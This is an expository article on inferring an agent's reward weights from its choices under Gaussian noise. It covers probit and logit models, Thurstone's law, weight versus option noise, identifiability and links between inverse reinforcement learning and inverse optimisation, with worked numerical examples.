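# Recovering reward weights from the choices of agents with Gaussian noise in their utilities

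## Inferring what an agent values from what it chooses

Recovering reward weights means inferring from an agent's choices how much it cares about each property of its options. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. In the version with Gaussian noise, each option's score is a weighted sum of its properties plus a random disturbance, and the agent chooses the option with the highest score. An observer sees the options and the choices but not the scores, and tries to estimate the weights.

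Economists, operations researchers and computer scientists all work on this problem, mostly under different names. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a review of the operations research work, lists routing choices, electricity consumption and medical treatments among the decisions analysed this way. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, in which Google Maps engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

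### The linear reward model

An option is anything the agent could pick, such as a route or a treatment plan. The observer describes each option by a list of numbers, its features, and writes them as a vector x. The reward weights w form a vector of the same length, with one weight per feature, and the option's noise-free utility is the dot product of the two:

u(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

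A feature that the agent dislikes has a negative weight. Given a menu of options, the agent picks the one with the highest utility.

Asking an agent for its weights often doesn't work. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) applied the linear model to highway driving, with features such as whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the right reward function for driving well. The linear model can also represent nonlinear preferences, because a feature can be any function of an option's raw properties, such as the square of its price. But the observer must have thought of the features that matter, because if the agent cares about something that no feature captures, no choice of w is correct.

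The running example has two features and true weights w = (2, 1). Option A = (1, 0) has one unit of the first feature and none of the second, and option B = (0, 1) has the reverse. A is worth 2 to the agent and B is worth 1, so without noise the agent always picks A.

### What noise-free choices reveal

An observer who sees the agent pick A over B learns only that w · A is at least w · B, which here means w₁ ≥ w₂. The true weights (2, 1) satisfy this, but so do (200, 1), (5, −3) and (−1, −2), the last of which belongs to an agent that dislikes both features. The choice rules out only half of the plane of possible weights.

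Suppose the agent now chooses between A and a third option, C = (0, 3). C is worth 3, so the agent picks it, and the observer learns that 3w₂ ≥ w₁. The two choices together give w₂ ≤ w₁ ≤ 3w₂, a wedge in which the first weight is between one and three times the second. Menus that offer A against (0, 1.9) and A against (0, 2.1) would narrow the ratio w₁/w₂ to between 1.9 and 2.1. No menu can determine the length of the weight vector, because (4, 2) and (0.02, 0.01) rank every set of options exactly as (2, 1) does.

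When an agent picks one of n options, the choice gives n − 1 linear inequalities on the weights w, one for each rejected option: w · (x_picked − x_rejected) ≥ 0. The weights that satisfy all of them form a cone, so if w belongs to it, every positive multiple of w does too. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (Bodur, Chan and Zhu, 2020) describes the same cone for problems with far too many options to list.

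The cone of weights that make the agent's pick a best option always contains w = 0, because an agent with zero weights is indifferent between all options. Zero is the only member when the pick lies strictly inside the convex hull of the other options. For example, suppose the agent picks (0, 0) from a menu that also holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The weights must then satisfy w₁ ≤ 0, w₂ ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, and only the zero vector meets all three conditions. An agent with linear utility never strictly prefers an intermediate option like this to all the others.

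The usual way to exclude the zero vector is to add a normalising constraint, as in *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of Fit* (Chan, Lee and Terekhov, 2015). For instance, requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1 turns (2, 1) into (2/3, 1/3). The constraint fixes the vector's length by convention and adds no information about the agent.

Inconsistent choices cause a worse problem. Suppose the agent meets A and B a second time and picks B. The observer must now add w₂ ≥ w₁ to w₁ ≥ w₂, so the half-plane shrinks to the line w₁ = w₂. Every vector on that line makes the agent indifferent between A and B, and the true vector is not on it. If the observer assumes that each pick was strictly better than the alternative, no weight vector fits. If the agent also reverses its choice between A and C once, even the weak inequalities leave only w = 0. Bodur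 and colleagues use "noisy" for this situation, in which no non-trivial parameters make the observed decisions optimal.

Rawat and Rust point out that in real data, different people in the same observed circumstances typically choose differently, which a rule that always selects the single best option cannot explain. A noise-free model gives the best option probability 1 and every other option probability 0, so one contrary pick among a thousand makes the data impossible under the true weights, just as it does under very wrong ones. The observer could instead search for the weights that violate the inequalities least, but would then need a way to compare one large violation with many small ones. A model of the noise provides a way to compare them, and it also makes the contrary picks useful. An agent that picks B over A once in a hundred trials has a larger utility gap between the two, relative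 to its noise, than one that picks B forty times.

### Where the noise enters

In economics, a random utility model is any model in which an agent maximises the sum of a fixed utility and a random one. Noise can enter at three points between the weights and the data.

- **Each option's utility.** The agent adds a separate random error to each option, so that A scores 2 + ε_A and B scores 1 + ε_B. It picks B when ε_B − ε_A exceeds 1. This is option noise.
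- **The weights.** The agent's weights themselves shift from one occasion to the next, from w to w + η, and the agent scores all the options with the shifted vector. It picks B when η₂ − η₁ exceeds 1. This is weight noise.
- **The recorded action.** The agent ranks the options correctly, but its hand slips or someone writes down the wrong answer.

Option noise and weight noise lead to the same condition for A and B alone, so no number of repetitions of that choice would distinguish them. Doubling the features of both options, to (2, 0) and (0, 2), would distinguish them, because the gap in utility grows from 1 to 2. Errors from option noise stay the same size, so the agent picks the option with lower utility less often, whereas errors from weight noise double along with the gap, so it does so as often as before. Weight noise also moves the utilities of options with similar features up and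 down together, while option noise is independent even for near-duplicates. If the clerk miswrites one answer in twenty, the rate of these recording errors stays the same however large the gap is.

Recovering weights from Gaussian utilities involves two kinds of noise, option noise and weight noise. Recording errors contaminate the data but don't change the utilities. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) lists three ways in which an observer's information can fall short: measurements may be corrupt, the agent may settle for less than the best, and the agent's true objective may lie outside the set the observer considers. In the last case, a perfectly consistent agent can look erratic even without noise, because it is responding to something the observer has left out.

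Researchers interpret the noise in different ways. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, it is a real part of the agent's utility that the agent sees and the observer does not, so an agent that picks B made the right choice on that occasion. Some work in machine learning treats the same randomness as a failure to optimise, which makes B a mistake. The two interpretations can give identical probabilities for a single choice, so an observer can't tell from the picks which is correct. The difference matters when acting on the agent's behalf, because a helper should respect the pick under the first interpretation but override it and follow w under the second.

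Gaussian noise follows the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which about 68 per cent of draws fall within one standard deviation (σ) of the mean and about 95 per cent within two. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's before noise, and the difference in noise ε_B − ε_A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the agent picks A with probability Φ(1), about 84 times in 100. This is the simplest case of the probit model.

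### Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimisation

Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a given reward over a series of decisions; the inverse problem is to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour. Russell (1998) proposed it informally in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied it in Markov decision processes, where each action affects the situation the agent faces next. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward that would make it behave well. They gave one algorithm for small problems with a separate reward for every state, one for rewards that are linear in features, and one for cases where the observer has only a sample of the agent's behaviour.

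All three assume that the behaviour is optimal, so all three face the problem of the cone. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) stresses that this is true even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, from the rewards that fit, the one that sets the observed behaviour furthest apart from the alternatives. This rule breaks the tie, but it isn't guaranteed to select the agent's own reward. As Rawat and Rust recount, Ziebart and colleagues later objected that such a method treats the demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives, when real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. That objection led the field towards probabilistic models of choice.

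Operations researchers call their version inverse optimisation. In an ordinary, or forward, problem, the vector of costs c is known and the task is to find the feasible solution x with the lowest total cost c · x. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, start from a given solution and an initial guess at the costs, and look for the smallest change to the guess that makes the solution optimal. Costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so the same approach applies to reward weights. If an observer's first guess at the weights is (1, 2) and the agent picks A over B, the guess must change so that w₁ ≥ w₂. The smallest total change is 1, which gives (2, 2), (1, 1) or any point between them. All these answers are on the edge of the cone, where the agent is indifferent between A and B, which shows how much the result depends on the guess.

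The idea came from geophysics. Burton and Toint brought it into mathematical programming in papers from 1992 and 1994. They studied seismic waves, which take the quickest path through the ground, and used arrival times to infer how fast the waves cross each patch of rock. Ahuja and Orlin proved that when the forward problem is a linear program (linear costs and linear constraints), the inverse problem is also one under two common measures of change, so it is practical to solve. A planner who already knows what drivers want can use the same mathematics to compute the smallest road tolls that would make them choose the routes the planner prefers.

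Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimisation developed largely separately. In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, Junca and Leiva (2025) say that the two fields address the same problem and that few researchers have explored the connection. Chan and colleagues treat inverse reinforcement learning as the inverse optimisation approach suited to large sequential problems. Both fields are related to older work in control theory, where Kalman posed an inverse problem for linear systems in 1964.

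### Four standards of success

An observer may want any of four things from an estimate, and an estimate can be good by one standard and bad by another.

The most demanding goal is to recover the exact weights, (2, 1). Noise-free choices aren't enough for this because they don't depend on the length of the weight vector. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that, for an objective of any shape, a strictly increasing transformation leaves the best decisions unchanged, so an observer can learn at most which decisions are optimal. They add that researchers can measure the distance between the estimated and true objectives only in a synthetic experiment, where they chose the true objective themselves.

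A weaker aim is to recover only the direction of the weights, meaning their proportions to one another. The estimate (4, 2) has the right proportions, so it ranks the options in every menu correctly, but it can still be wrong about how reliably the agent follows that ranking. With the noise from the earlier example, an agent with the true weights chooses B about 16 times in 100, while (4, 2) predicts about 2 times in 100.

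Often the observer only needs to identify the best option. The estimate (3, 1) has the wrong proportions, yet it correctly ranks A above B. Abbeel and Ng designed their driving method with this goal. Their algorithm looks for behaviour that has nearly the same feature totals as the expert's. Because reward is a weighted sum of those totals, the two behaviours earn nearly the same reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, as Abbeel and Ng acknowledge, but someone who only wants a competent driver doesn't need it.

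An error in the estimated weights matters to someone who wants correct predictions in new situations. If the agent can keep A or switch to (0, 2.5), the true utilities are 2 and 2.5, so it switches. The estimated weights (3, 1) give utilities of 3 and 2.5 and predict that it keeps A. Yet the estimate is only about 8 degrees off in direction, and its cosine similarity to the true weights is 0.99, which would look like success in most reports. Economists estimate preferences largely to make predictions of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been among the world's highest for so long that past data contain little evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same buyers would act under others. Rawat and Rust also warn that rewards which explain existing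 behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the environment changes, so a perfect fit to past choices is weak evidence that such a forecast is right.

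## How Gaussian noise turns utilities into choice probabilities

The agent picks A over B when A's noisy utility is higher, that is, when w · x_A + ε_A > w · x_B + ε_B. Collecting the errors on one side gives

ε_B − ε_A < w · (x_A − x_B)

so the choice depends only on whether the difference between the two errors stays below the utility gap. Suppose the errors are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The difference of two independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. Its mean here is 0, and its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ², because subtracting an independent error adds as much uncertainty as adding one. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore √2σ. Dividing both sides of the inequality by √2σ leaves a standard normal variable on the left, which gives the binary probit formula:

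P(A over B) = Φ( w · (x_A − x_B) / (√2 σ) )

In the running example, the utility gap is 2 − 1 = 1. With σ = 1, the agent picks A with probability Φ(0.707) = 0.760. If σ rises to 10, the probability falls to 0.528, close to a coin toss. As σ approaches zero, the probability approaches 1, as in the noise-free model.

The earlier figure of 84 picks in 100 assumes that the difference ε_B − ε_A has a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to σ = 0.707 for each option. Both conventions are common. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) presents one model with the √2 and one without it. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) gives each error a variance of one half so that the √2 disappears. Mixing up the conventions makes the length of the weight vector wrong by a factor of 1.41 but does not affect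 its direction.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The formula comes from psychology. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. He noticed that people who compare the same two specimens on different occasions do not always give the same answer, and concluded that a specimen's effect on the observer fluctuates. His law recovers the distance between two specimens from the proportion of judgments that favour the first:

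S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the psychological scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. The term x₁₂ is the observed proportion converted into standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(p). The law is the probit formula solved for the utility gap. In Case V, the simplest of Thurstone's five versions, the fluctuations are equal in size and uncorrelated, and the law reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂ when σ is the unit of measurement. An observer who sees A win 76 per cent of the time would convert that to 0.707, multiply by 1.4142 and recover the true gap of 1.

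Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing of the specimens makes the fluctuations normal, so he treated their normality as a matter of definition rather than a fact about minds. He argued that experiments could test whether a single spacing makes the fluctuations normal for every specimen at once. He recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but it became the standard version.

Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that Case V does not need Thurstone's assumption that the errors are uncorrelated. They may be correlated, provided every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the difference is then 2σ²(1 − ρ), and since the unit of the scale is arbitrary, the method works as before. For example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and the shared part cancels when the judge compares them. Mosteller thought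 equal correlations were a far more realistic assumption than zero correlations, because it is easy to imagine attitude questions with correlations of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42 but hard to imagine a set with none. Case V is now usually called the Thurstone–Mosteller model, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) notes.

Thurstone's model gives each item its own position S on a scale and uses no features. Replacing S with w · x gives the model used here, so observations of some options help predict choices among others with different features.

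### Noise in the weights

Write d for the feature difference x_A − x_B. Under weight noise, the agent picks A when (w + η) · d > 0. The disturbance η has mean zero and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each weight on its diagonal and the covariances between weights elsewhere. The product η · d is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with variance d′Σd. For two features this is

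d′Σd = d₁²Σ₁₁ + 2d₁d₂Σ₁₂ + d₂²Σ₂₂

and the choice probability becomes

P(A over B) = Φ( w · d / √(d′Σd) )

If the two weights fluctuate independently with variance 1, then for d = (1, −1) the utility difference has variance 2 and the choice probability is Φ(0.707) = 0.760. Option noise with σ = 1 gave the same probability.

Doubling every feature changes the probability of picking A under option noise but not under weight noise. Under option noise, the probability rises to Φ(2/1.414) = 0.921. Under weight noise, the standard deviation doubles to 2.828 along with the gap, so the probability stays at 0.760. If A and B have only a tenth of their original features, the probability falls to 0.53 under option noise and is still 0.760 under weight noise.

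With noise in the weights, the agent's reliability depends on the direction of the feature difference and not on its size. Suppose two options differ only in the first feature, whose average weight is 2. The average utility gap is twice the feature difference, and the gap's standard deviation equals the feature difference, so the agent picks the option with more of the feature with probability Φ(2) = 0.977. It picks the other option only when noise pushes the first weight below zero, making it temporarily dislike a feature it normally likes. If the options differ only in the second feature, whose average weight is 1, the noise reverses the agent's preference more often, and the probability of picking the option with more of that feature is Φ(1) = 0.841.

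An agent may have both kinds of noise. If they are independent, their variances add, and the denominator becomes √(2σ² + d′Σd). With σ = 1 and unit weight variances, the agent picks A 69 per cent of the time in the original menu, 74 per cent after doubling and just under 76 per cent after a tenfold enlargement. Option noise matters less as the stakes grow, but weight noise keeps the probability of picking A from approaching 1.

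### Three or more options

With three options, the agent picks the one whose noisy utility is higher than both of the others. Suppose σ = 1 and A, B and the earlier option C = (0, 3) have utilities 2, 1 and 3. The agent picks A when ε_B − ε_A is below 1 and ε_C − ε_A is below −1. On a graph with ε_B − ε_A on the horizontal axis and ε_C − ε_A on the vertical axis, both conditions hold in the quarter-plane to the left of and below the point (1, −1). The two differences have a joint Gaussian distribution with elliptical contours centred on the origin, and the probability of picking A is the probability that they fall in this quarter-plane, about 0.224.

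The cloud tilts upwards because both axes contain ε_A. Each difference has variance 2 and the covariance between them is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities ignores this correlation and gives 0.760 × 0.240 = 0.182, which is too low because a draw that raises A's utility raises it relative to both other options. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out this error in general form.

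Multiplying would be correct if the agent compared A with B, and then A with C, drawing new noise each time. But the agent could then contradict itself. If the agent in this example compared all three pairs this way, its preferences would form a cycle about 10 per cent of the time, for instance A over B, B over C and C over A. When it picks once from the full menu, it ranks all three options using a single set of errors, so no cycle can arise.

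For m options there are m − 1 error differences, and the probability of a pick is a Gaussian integral over a region with m − 1 dimensions. As *Leading the field* (2014) observes, such probabilities usually have no simple closed form. Independent option noise is easier than the general case. Once the error of option i is fixed at σz, the other errors are independent of one another, and only one integral remains:

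P(i) = ∫ φ(z) ∏ Φ( z + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/σ ) dz

Here φ is the standard normal density, uᵢ is the noise-free utility of option i, and the product is over every other option j. If the errors are correlated, this shortcut generally doesn't work and the probabilities have to be approximated numerically.

Weight noise has a simpler geometry than option noise because every option's score depends on the same noisy weight vector. As in the noise-free case, each option has a cone of weights that make it the best. The noisy vector has a Gaussian distribution centered on w, and an option's choice probability is the probability that this vector falls inside its cone. With two features, the cones and the distribution are two-dimensional however many options there are. If an option is strictly inside the convex hull of the others, its cone contains only the zero vector, so an agent with weight noise alone never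 picks it, whereas option noise would give it some chance of being chosen, as it does every option.

### Gumbel noise and the logit model

Most applied work replaces the Gaussian errors with Gumbel errors. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and in its standard form a draw falls below v with probability exp(−exp(−v)). The difference of two independent Gumbel errors with the same scale s follows the logistic distribution, which has a simple formula:

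P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/s))

With more than two options, the probability of picking option i is exp(uᵢ/s) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ/s) over all the options. This is the logit model, which computer scientists call softmax and which is also called the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two options. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) places the probit and the logit in one family, in which the probability of preferring one item to another is F(difference in utility) for some fixed function F. For the probit, F is the normal cumulative distribution function, and for the logit it is the logistic one.

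The two curves have nearly the same shape but different scales. At a utility gap of zero, the standard normal curve has a slope of 0.399 and the standard logistic curve has a slope of 0.25, so logit utilities must be about 1.6 times as large to produce the same slope. Matching the curves at a higher choice probability gives a larger factor, which reaches 1.75 at about 93 per cent. A factor of 1.702 keeps the curves within one percentage point of each other everywhere. Tsukida and Gupta match the variances instead, which gives a factor of π/√3, or about 1.81.

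No factor makes the tails agree. The table uses 1.702 and measures the utility gap in standard deviations of the Gaussian error difference.

| Utility gap | Worse option picked, probit | Worse option picked, logit |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.60% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.11% |

At a gap of 4, the logit agent picks the option with lower utility about once in 900 choices and the probit agent about once in 32,000. One such pick is therefore much stronger evidence against the assumed weights under the probit. The difference matters less when an observer converts moderate choice frequencies into utilities. With the variances matched, a 60 per cent share implies a gap of 0.25 under the probit and 0.22 under the logit, and a 99 per cent share implies 2.33 and 2.53. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which describes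 software for fitting such models, supports using Bradley–Terry instead of Case V partly because their estimates are nearly identical. Another reason is that Bradley–Terry is easier to compute, although Tsukida and Gupta consider that advantage negligible on modern computers when the choices are between pairs.

### Near-duplicates and irrelevant alternatives

The models can give very different choice probabilities on longer menus even when they give the same probabilities for every pair. The table below adds a new option, D = (0.99, 0.02), to A and B. D has the same utility as A, 2.00, and almost the same features. In every row, the agent picks B 24.0 per cent of the time when only A and B are available. The Gaussian rows use σ = 1 or unit weight variances, and the Gumbel scale is set to match.

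| Noise | A | D | B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent Gumbel (logit) | 43.2% | 43.2% | 13.6% |
| Independent Gaussian (option noise) | 44.3% | 44.3% | 11.3% |
| Gaussian weight noise | 49.9% | 26.4% | 23.6% |

If B is driving to work and A is a bus, then D is a second bus on almost the same route. D should take its passengers mainly from A, and under weight noise it does. The errors of A and D then have a correlation of more than 0.999, so when the noise makes driving more attractive than one bus, it nearly always makes driving more attractive than the other. With independent errors, the second bus has a separate chance of beating driving, and B loses about half its share.

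Under weight noise, A and D are chosen at different rates despite having equal utility at the average weights (2, 1), because the cones of weights where each is best differ in size. Among positive weights, A is best when w₁ is more than twice w₂, B is best when w₁ is less than about 0.99 times w₂, and D is best in between. The average weights are on the border between A and D, but A's cone extends much further from that border than D's.

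In the logit row, A is 3.17 times as likely to be chosen as B both before and after D is added, because the ratio of their probabilities, exp((u_A − u_B)/s), does not depend on the other options. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and psychologists call it Luce's choice axiom. The other rows lack it. Adding D raises the ratio from 3.17 to 3.92 under independent Gaussian noise and lowers it to 2.11 under weight noise.

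Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that if the errors are independent and identically distributed, the axiom holds for menus of three only when they follow the Gumbel distribution (his "double exponential"). For pairs alone, other distributions work as well. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* includes one example, in which each item has a random strength drawn from an exponential distribution and the stronger item wins. Taking logarithms turns the strengths into utilities plus noise. Choices between two options cannot distinguish this model from the logit. If A has an average strength of 3.17 and B of 1, A wins 76.0 per cent of the time in both. Adding D, with the same average strength as A, leaves B with 9.3 per cent of the picks in this model and 13.6 per cent in the logit.

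*A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Hausman and Wise, 1978) brought weight noise into economics. Hausman and Wise considered the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a probit with correlated errors, in which tastes for the attributes of the options vary from person to person. Economists call this a random-coefficient probit. Each person's weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution around the population average, so the weight-noise formula, with option noise added where needed, gives the probability of a single choice by a randomly selected person. Hausman and Wise applied the model to commuters choosing among three ways of travelling to central Washington, and its predictions differed substantially from those of a logit. They thought it quite feasible to extend the model to four or five alternatives with the computing methods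 of the time.

*Probit*, a textbook chapter (Train, 2012), says that the probit overcomes three limits of the logit. It can represent random variation in tastes, allow more realistic substitution between options, and handle unobserved influences that persist over time. These advantages come from the correlations that the probit permits rather than from the Gaussian shape of the noise. In the bus example, independent Gaussian errors lowered the probability of driving even more than Gumbel errors did. When each commuter chooses only once, unusual weights that persist look identical to weights that change every morning, but over a week only the persistent weights will lead to similar choices.

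## What choice frequencies reveal about the weights

Suppose the agent faces each menu so many times that the observer knows every choice probability exactly. The data identify the weights if only one weight vector could have produced those probabilities. The observer cannot recover some parts of the weights, however much data they collect.

### Scale and location

An agent with weights (4, 2) and σ = 2 chooses each option with the same frequency as an agent with weights (2, 1) and σ = 1. No menu can distinguish the two agents, because the choice probabilities depend on w and σ only through the ratio w/σ. The usual convention is to set σ = 1 and report the weights in units of the noise. A longer estimated weight vector can then mean either that the agent cares more about the features or that its utilities are less noisy.

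Utilities also have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every option's utility leaves the agent's ranking the same for every draw of the noise, so the observer can learn only the differences between utilities. A feature that takes the same value for all the options on a menu adds the same amount to each utility, so choices from that menu reveal nothing about its weight. If all of a commuter's routes end at the same office, for instance, the choice of route doesn't show how much the commuter likes the office.

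The observer also cannot recover every weight when features always vary together. If every menu pairs options whose features differ by a multiple of (1, −1), the observer learns w₁ − w₂ but not w₁ + w₂, so the weights (12, 11) fit as well as (2, 1). The observer can identify the whole vector only if the feature differences span the feature space. The same limit applies to a group of agents whose weights scatter around a common vector. Agents that plan ahead add a further ambiguity, because some ways of moving reward between states do not change their behaviour.

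### Solving for the weights

Two menus are enough to recover both weights in the running example. The agent picks A = (1, 0) over B = (0, 1) in 76.0 per cent of choices, and it picks (1, 1) over (0, 0) in 98.3 per cent. Inverting the probit formula turns each share into a utility gap in units of σ:

w₁ − w₂ = √2 Φ⁻¹(0.760) = 1.41 × 0.71 = 1

w₁ + w₂ = √2 Φ⁻¹(0.983) = 1.41 × 2.12 = 3

Adding the equations gives 2w₁ = 4, so w = (2, 1). With k features, the observer needs k menus whose feature differences are linearly independent.

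Choices from any further menu can test the model. Option noise with σ = 1 implies that the agent picks (1, 0) over (0, 0) with probability Φ(2/√2), or 92.1 per cent. Weight noise with unit variances would have produced the same shares on the first two menus, but here it implies 97.7 per cent. The estimated ratio of the weights also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. An observer who assumed Gumbel noise would conclude from the original two shares that the first weight is 1.79 times the second, when it is twice the second.

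### Why noise helps

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the constraints that different kinds of feedback place on an unknown reward. Under the logit model, knowing how often one course of action is chosen over another gives an equation for the difference in their total reward, while knowing only which one is preferred gives an inequality. The same is true under the probit model. When there are two unknown weights, an inequality narrows them to a half-plane and an equation narrows them to a line, so two equations determine both weights if their lines are not parallel.

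Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a strong version of this result for sequential problems. Unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour, made with logit noise of a known scale, determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Noise-free comparisons never determine the scale of the rewards, and in some environments they reveal little more than the rewards' order and which are zero.

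They warn that the result relies "very heavily" on the exact structure of the noise. The result also holds for Gaussian noise in the options' utilities, because Φ rises strictly with the utility gap, so each choice share corresponds to one gap. It fails for recording errors because their rate doesn't depend on the gap.

When utility is linear in the features, noise-free choices can reveal more than how the agent ranks the options, since a series of menus whose options are ever closer in utility narrows the range of w₁/w₂. Choice frequencies give this ratio from two menus instead of an endless series, along with the length of the weight vector relative to the noise.

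Too little noise makes the weights hard to recover from finite data. If σ were 0.1 in the running example, the agent would pick B over A about once in 1.3 trillion choices. The share of choices going to B would still identify the gap in principle, but nobody could collect enough choices to measure that share.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents in 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward vectors. An observer who knew the agent's decision rule watched up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each reward vector. With 30 steps, the observer learned more from a logit agent with a well-chosen noise level than from a perfectly rational one, although extreme noise levels often made inference worse. Several systematic biases, including optimism, also helped. These gains depended on a correct model of the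 agent, and an observer who treated a biased agent as merely noisy could end up with worse beliefs than one who had not watched it at all.

### The expected maximum

For menus of three or more options, only one set of utility differences fits the choice probabilities if the observer knows the noise distribution and the noise has full support. Full support means that errors near any given combination of values have a positive probability, which is true of independent Gaussian noise on each option. The proof is short, but the result is less obvious than for two options because the probit probabilities are integrals with no simple formula to invert.

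The proof uses the expected maximum, which is the average, over the noise, of the best option's noisy utility:

W(u) = E[ max (uᵢ + εᵢ) ]

The maximum is over the options i on the menu. If A and B have utilities 2 and 1 and σ = 1, W is 2.20. This is higher than A's utility of 2 because the agent chooses B whenever the noise makes B better.

**The slopes of W are the choice probabilities.** Raise A's utility by a tiny amount δ. In the draws where A was already the best option, the maximum rises by δ. In the other draws it does not change, apart from near-ties, which become negligible as δ shrinks. The average therefore rises by δ times the probability that A is best, so

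∂W/∂uᵢ = P(i)

In the example, raising A's utility from 2 to 2.1 raises W by 0.077. This is slightly more than the 0.076 predicted from the slope at the starting point, because the slope equals A's choice probability, which rises with A's utility. Economists call this equality the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem. *How McFadden met Rockafellar and learnt to do more with less* (Sørensen and Fosgerau, 2020) extended it to noise of any distribution, including noise that produces ties.

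**W is strictly convex, apart from shifts that add the same constant to every utility.** If two utility vectors u and v differ by more than a constant, some option i gains more than some option j in moving from u to v. Because the noise has full support, there is a positive probability that j is the best option at u and i is the best at v. For such a draw, the maximum utility rises faster near v than near u, so its value at the midpoint is strictly below the average of its values at u and v. For every other draw, the midpoint value is at most that average. Averaging over all draws therefore puts W strictly below the straight line that joins its values at u and v.

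**Different utility differences therefore give different probabilities.** Suppose u and v both produced the same vector of choice probabilities p. A strictly convex function lies above its tangents, so

W(v) > W(u) + p · (v − u)

W(u) > W(v) + p · (u − v)

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 0, which is impossible. The probabilities therefore determine the utility differences, and these determine w/σ if the feature differences span the feature space.

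The argument also applies to the weights. If uᵢ = w · xᵢ, then W is a function of w, and its gradient with respect to w is the sum of P(i)xᵢ, the average feature vector of the chosen option. For A and B, this average is (0.760, 0.240).

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, proved the corresponding result for weight noise, which they used to train machine learning systems that contain discrete decisions. If the noise has a positive density over all weight vectors and the convex hull of the options has a non-empty interior, each weight vector produces a different average choice. This version is needed because weight noise alone does not have full support across the options when there are more options than features.

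The hull of A and B is only a line segment, so these two options alone do not meet the condition. Adding the option (0, 0) makes the hull a triangle. With weights (2, 1) and independent weight noise of variance 1, the average chosen feature vector is then (0.758, 0.238). No other weights produce this average under the same noise, so a single menu of three options can identify both weights.

### Hotz and Miller's inversion

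Economists usually credit the one-to-one result to Hotz and Miller (1993), who needed it to study people making decisions over time. Their method estimates how often people choose each action in each situation, converts those frequencies into the values people place on the actions, and fits the model's parameters to those values. The researcher never has to solve the agent's planning problem, which is the part of other methods that takes the most computation.

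As Norets and Takahashi (2013) explain in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*, Hotz and Miller's original proof showed that no two sets of utility differences produce the same probabilities, but not that every set of positive probabilities comes from some utilities. Estimated frequencies are never exactly right, so a researcher using Gaussian noise might have tried to invert frequencies that no utilities could produce. Norets and Takahashi proved that this cannot happen if the noise has a density. Hofbauer and Sandholm had proved the same result in 2002 under stronger assumptions, but econometricians had apparently not noticed it.

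The result also implies that if the utilities are free to take any values, every noise distribution of this kind can fit the shares exactly, so the shares contain no evidence about the noise. They can provide such evidence only if the utilities are restricted, for example by assuming that the same weights apply on every menu. The third menu in the running example could distinguish option noise from weight noise only because of that assumption.

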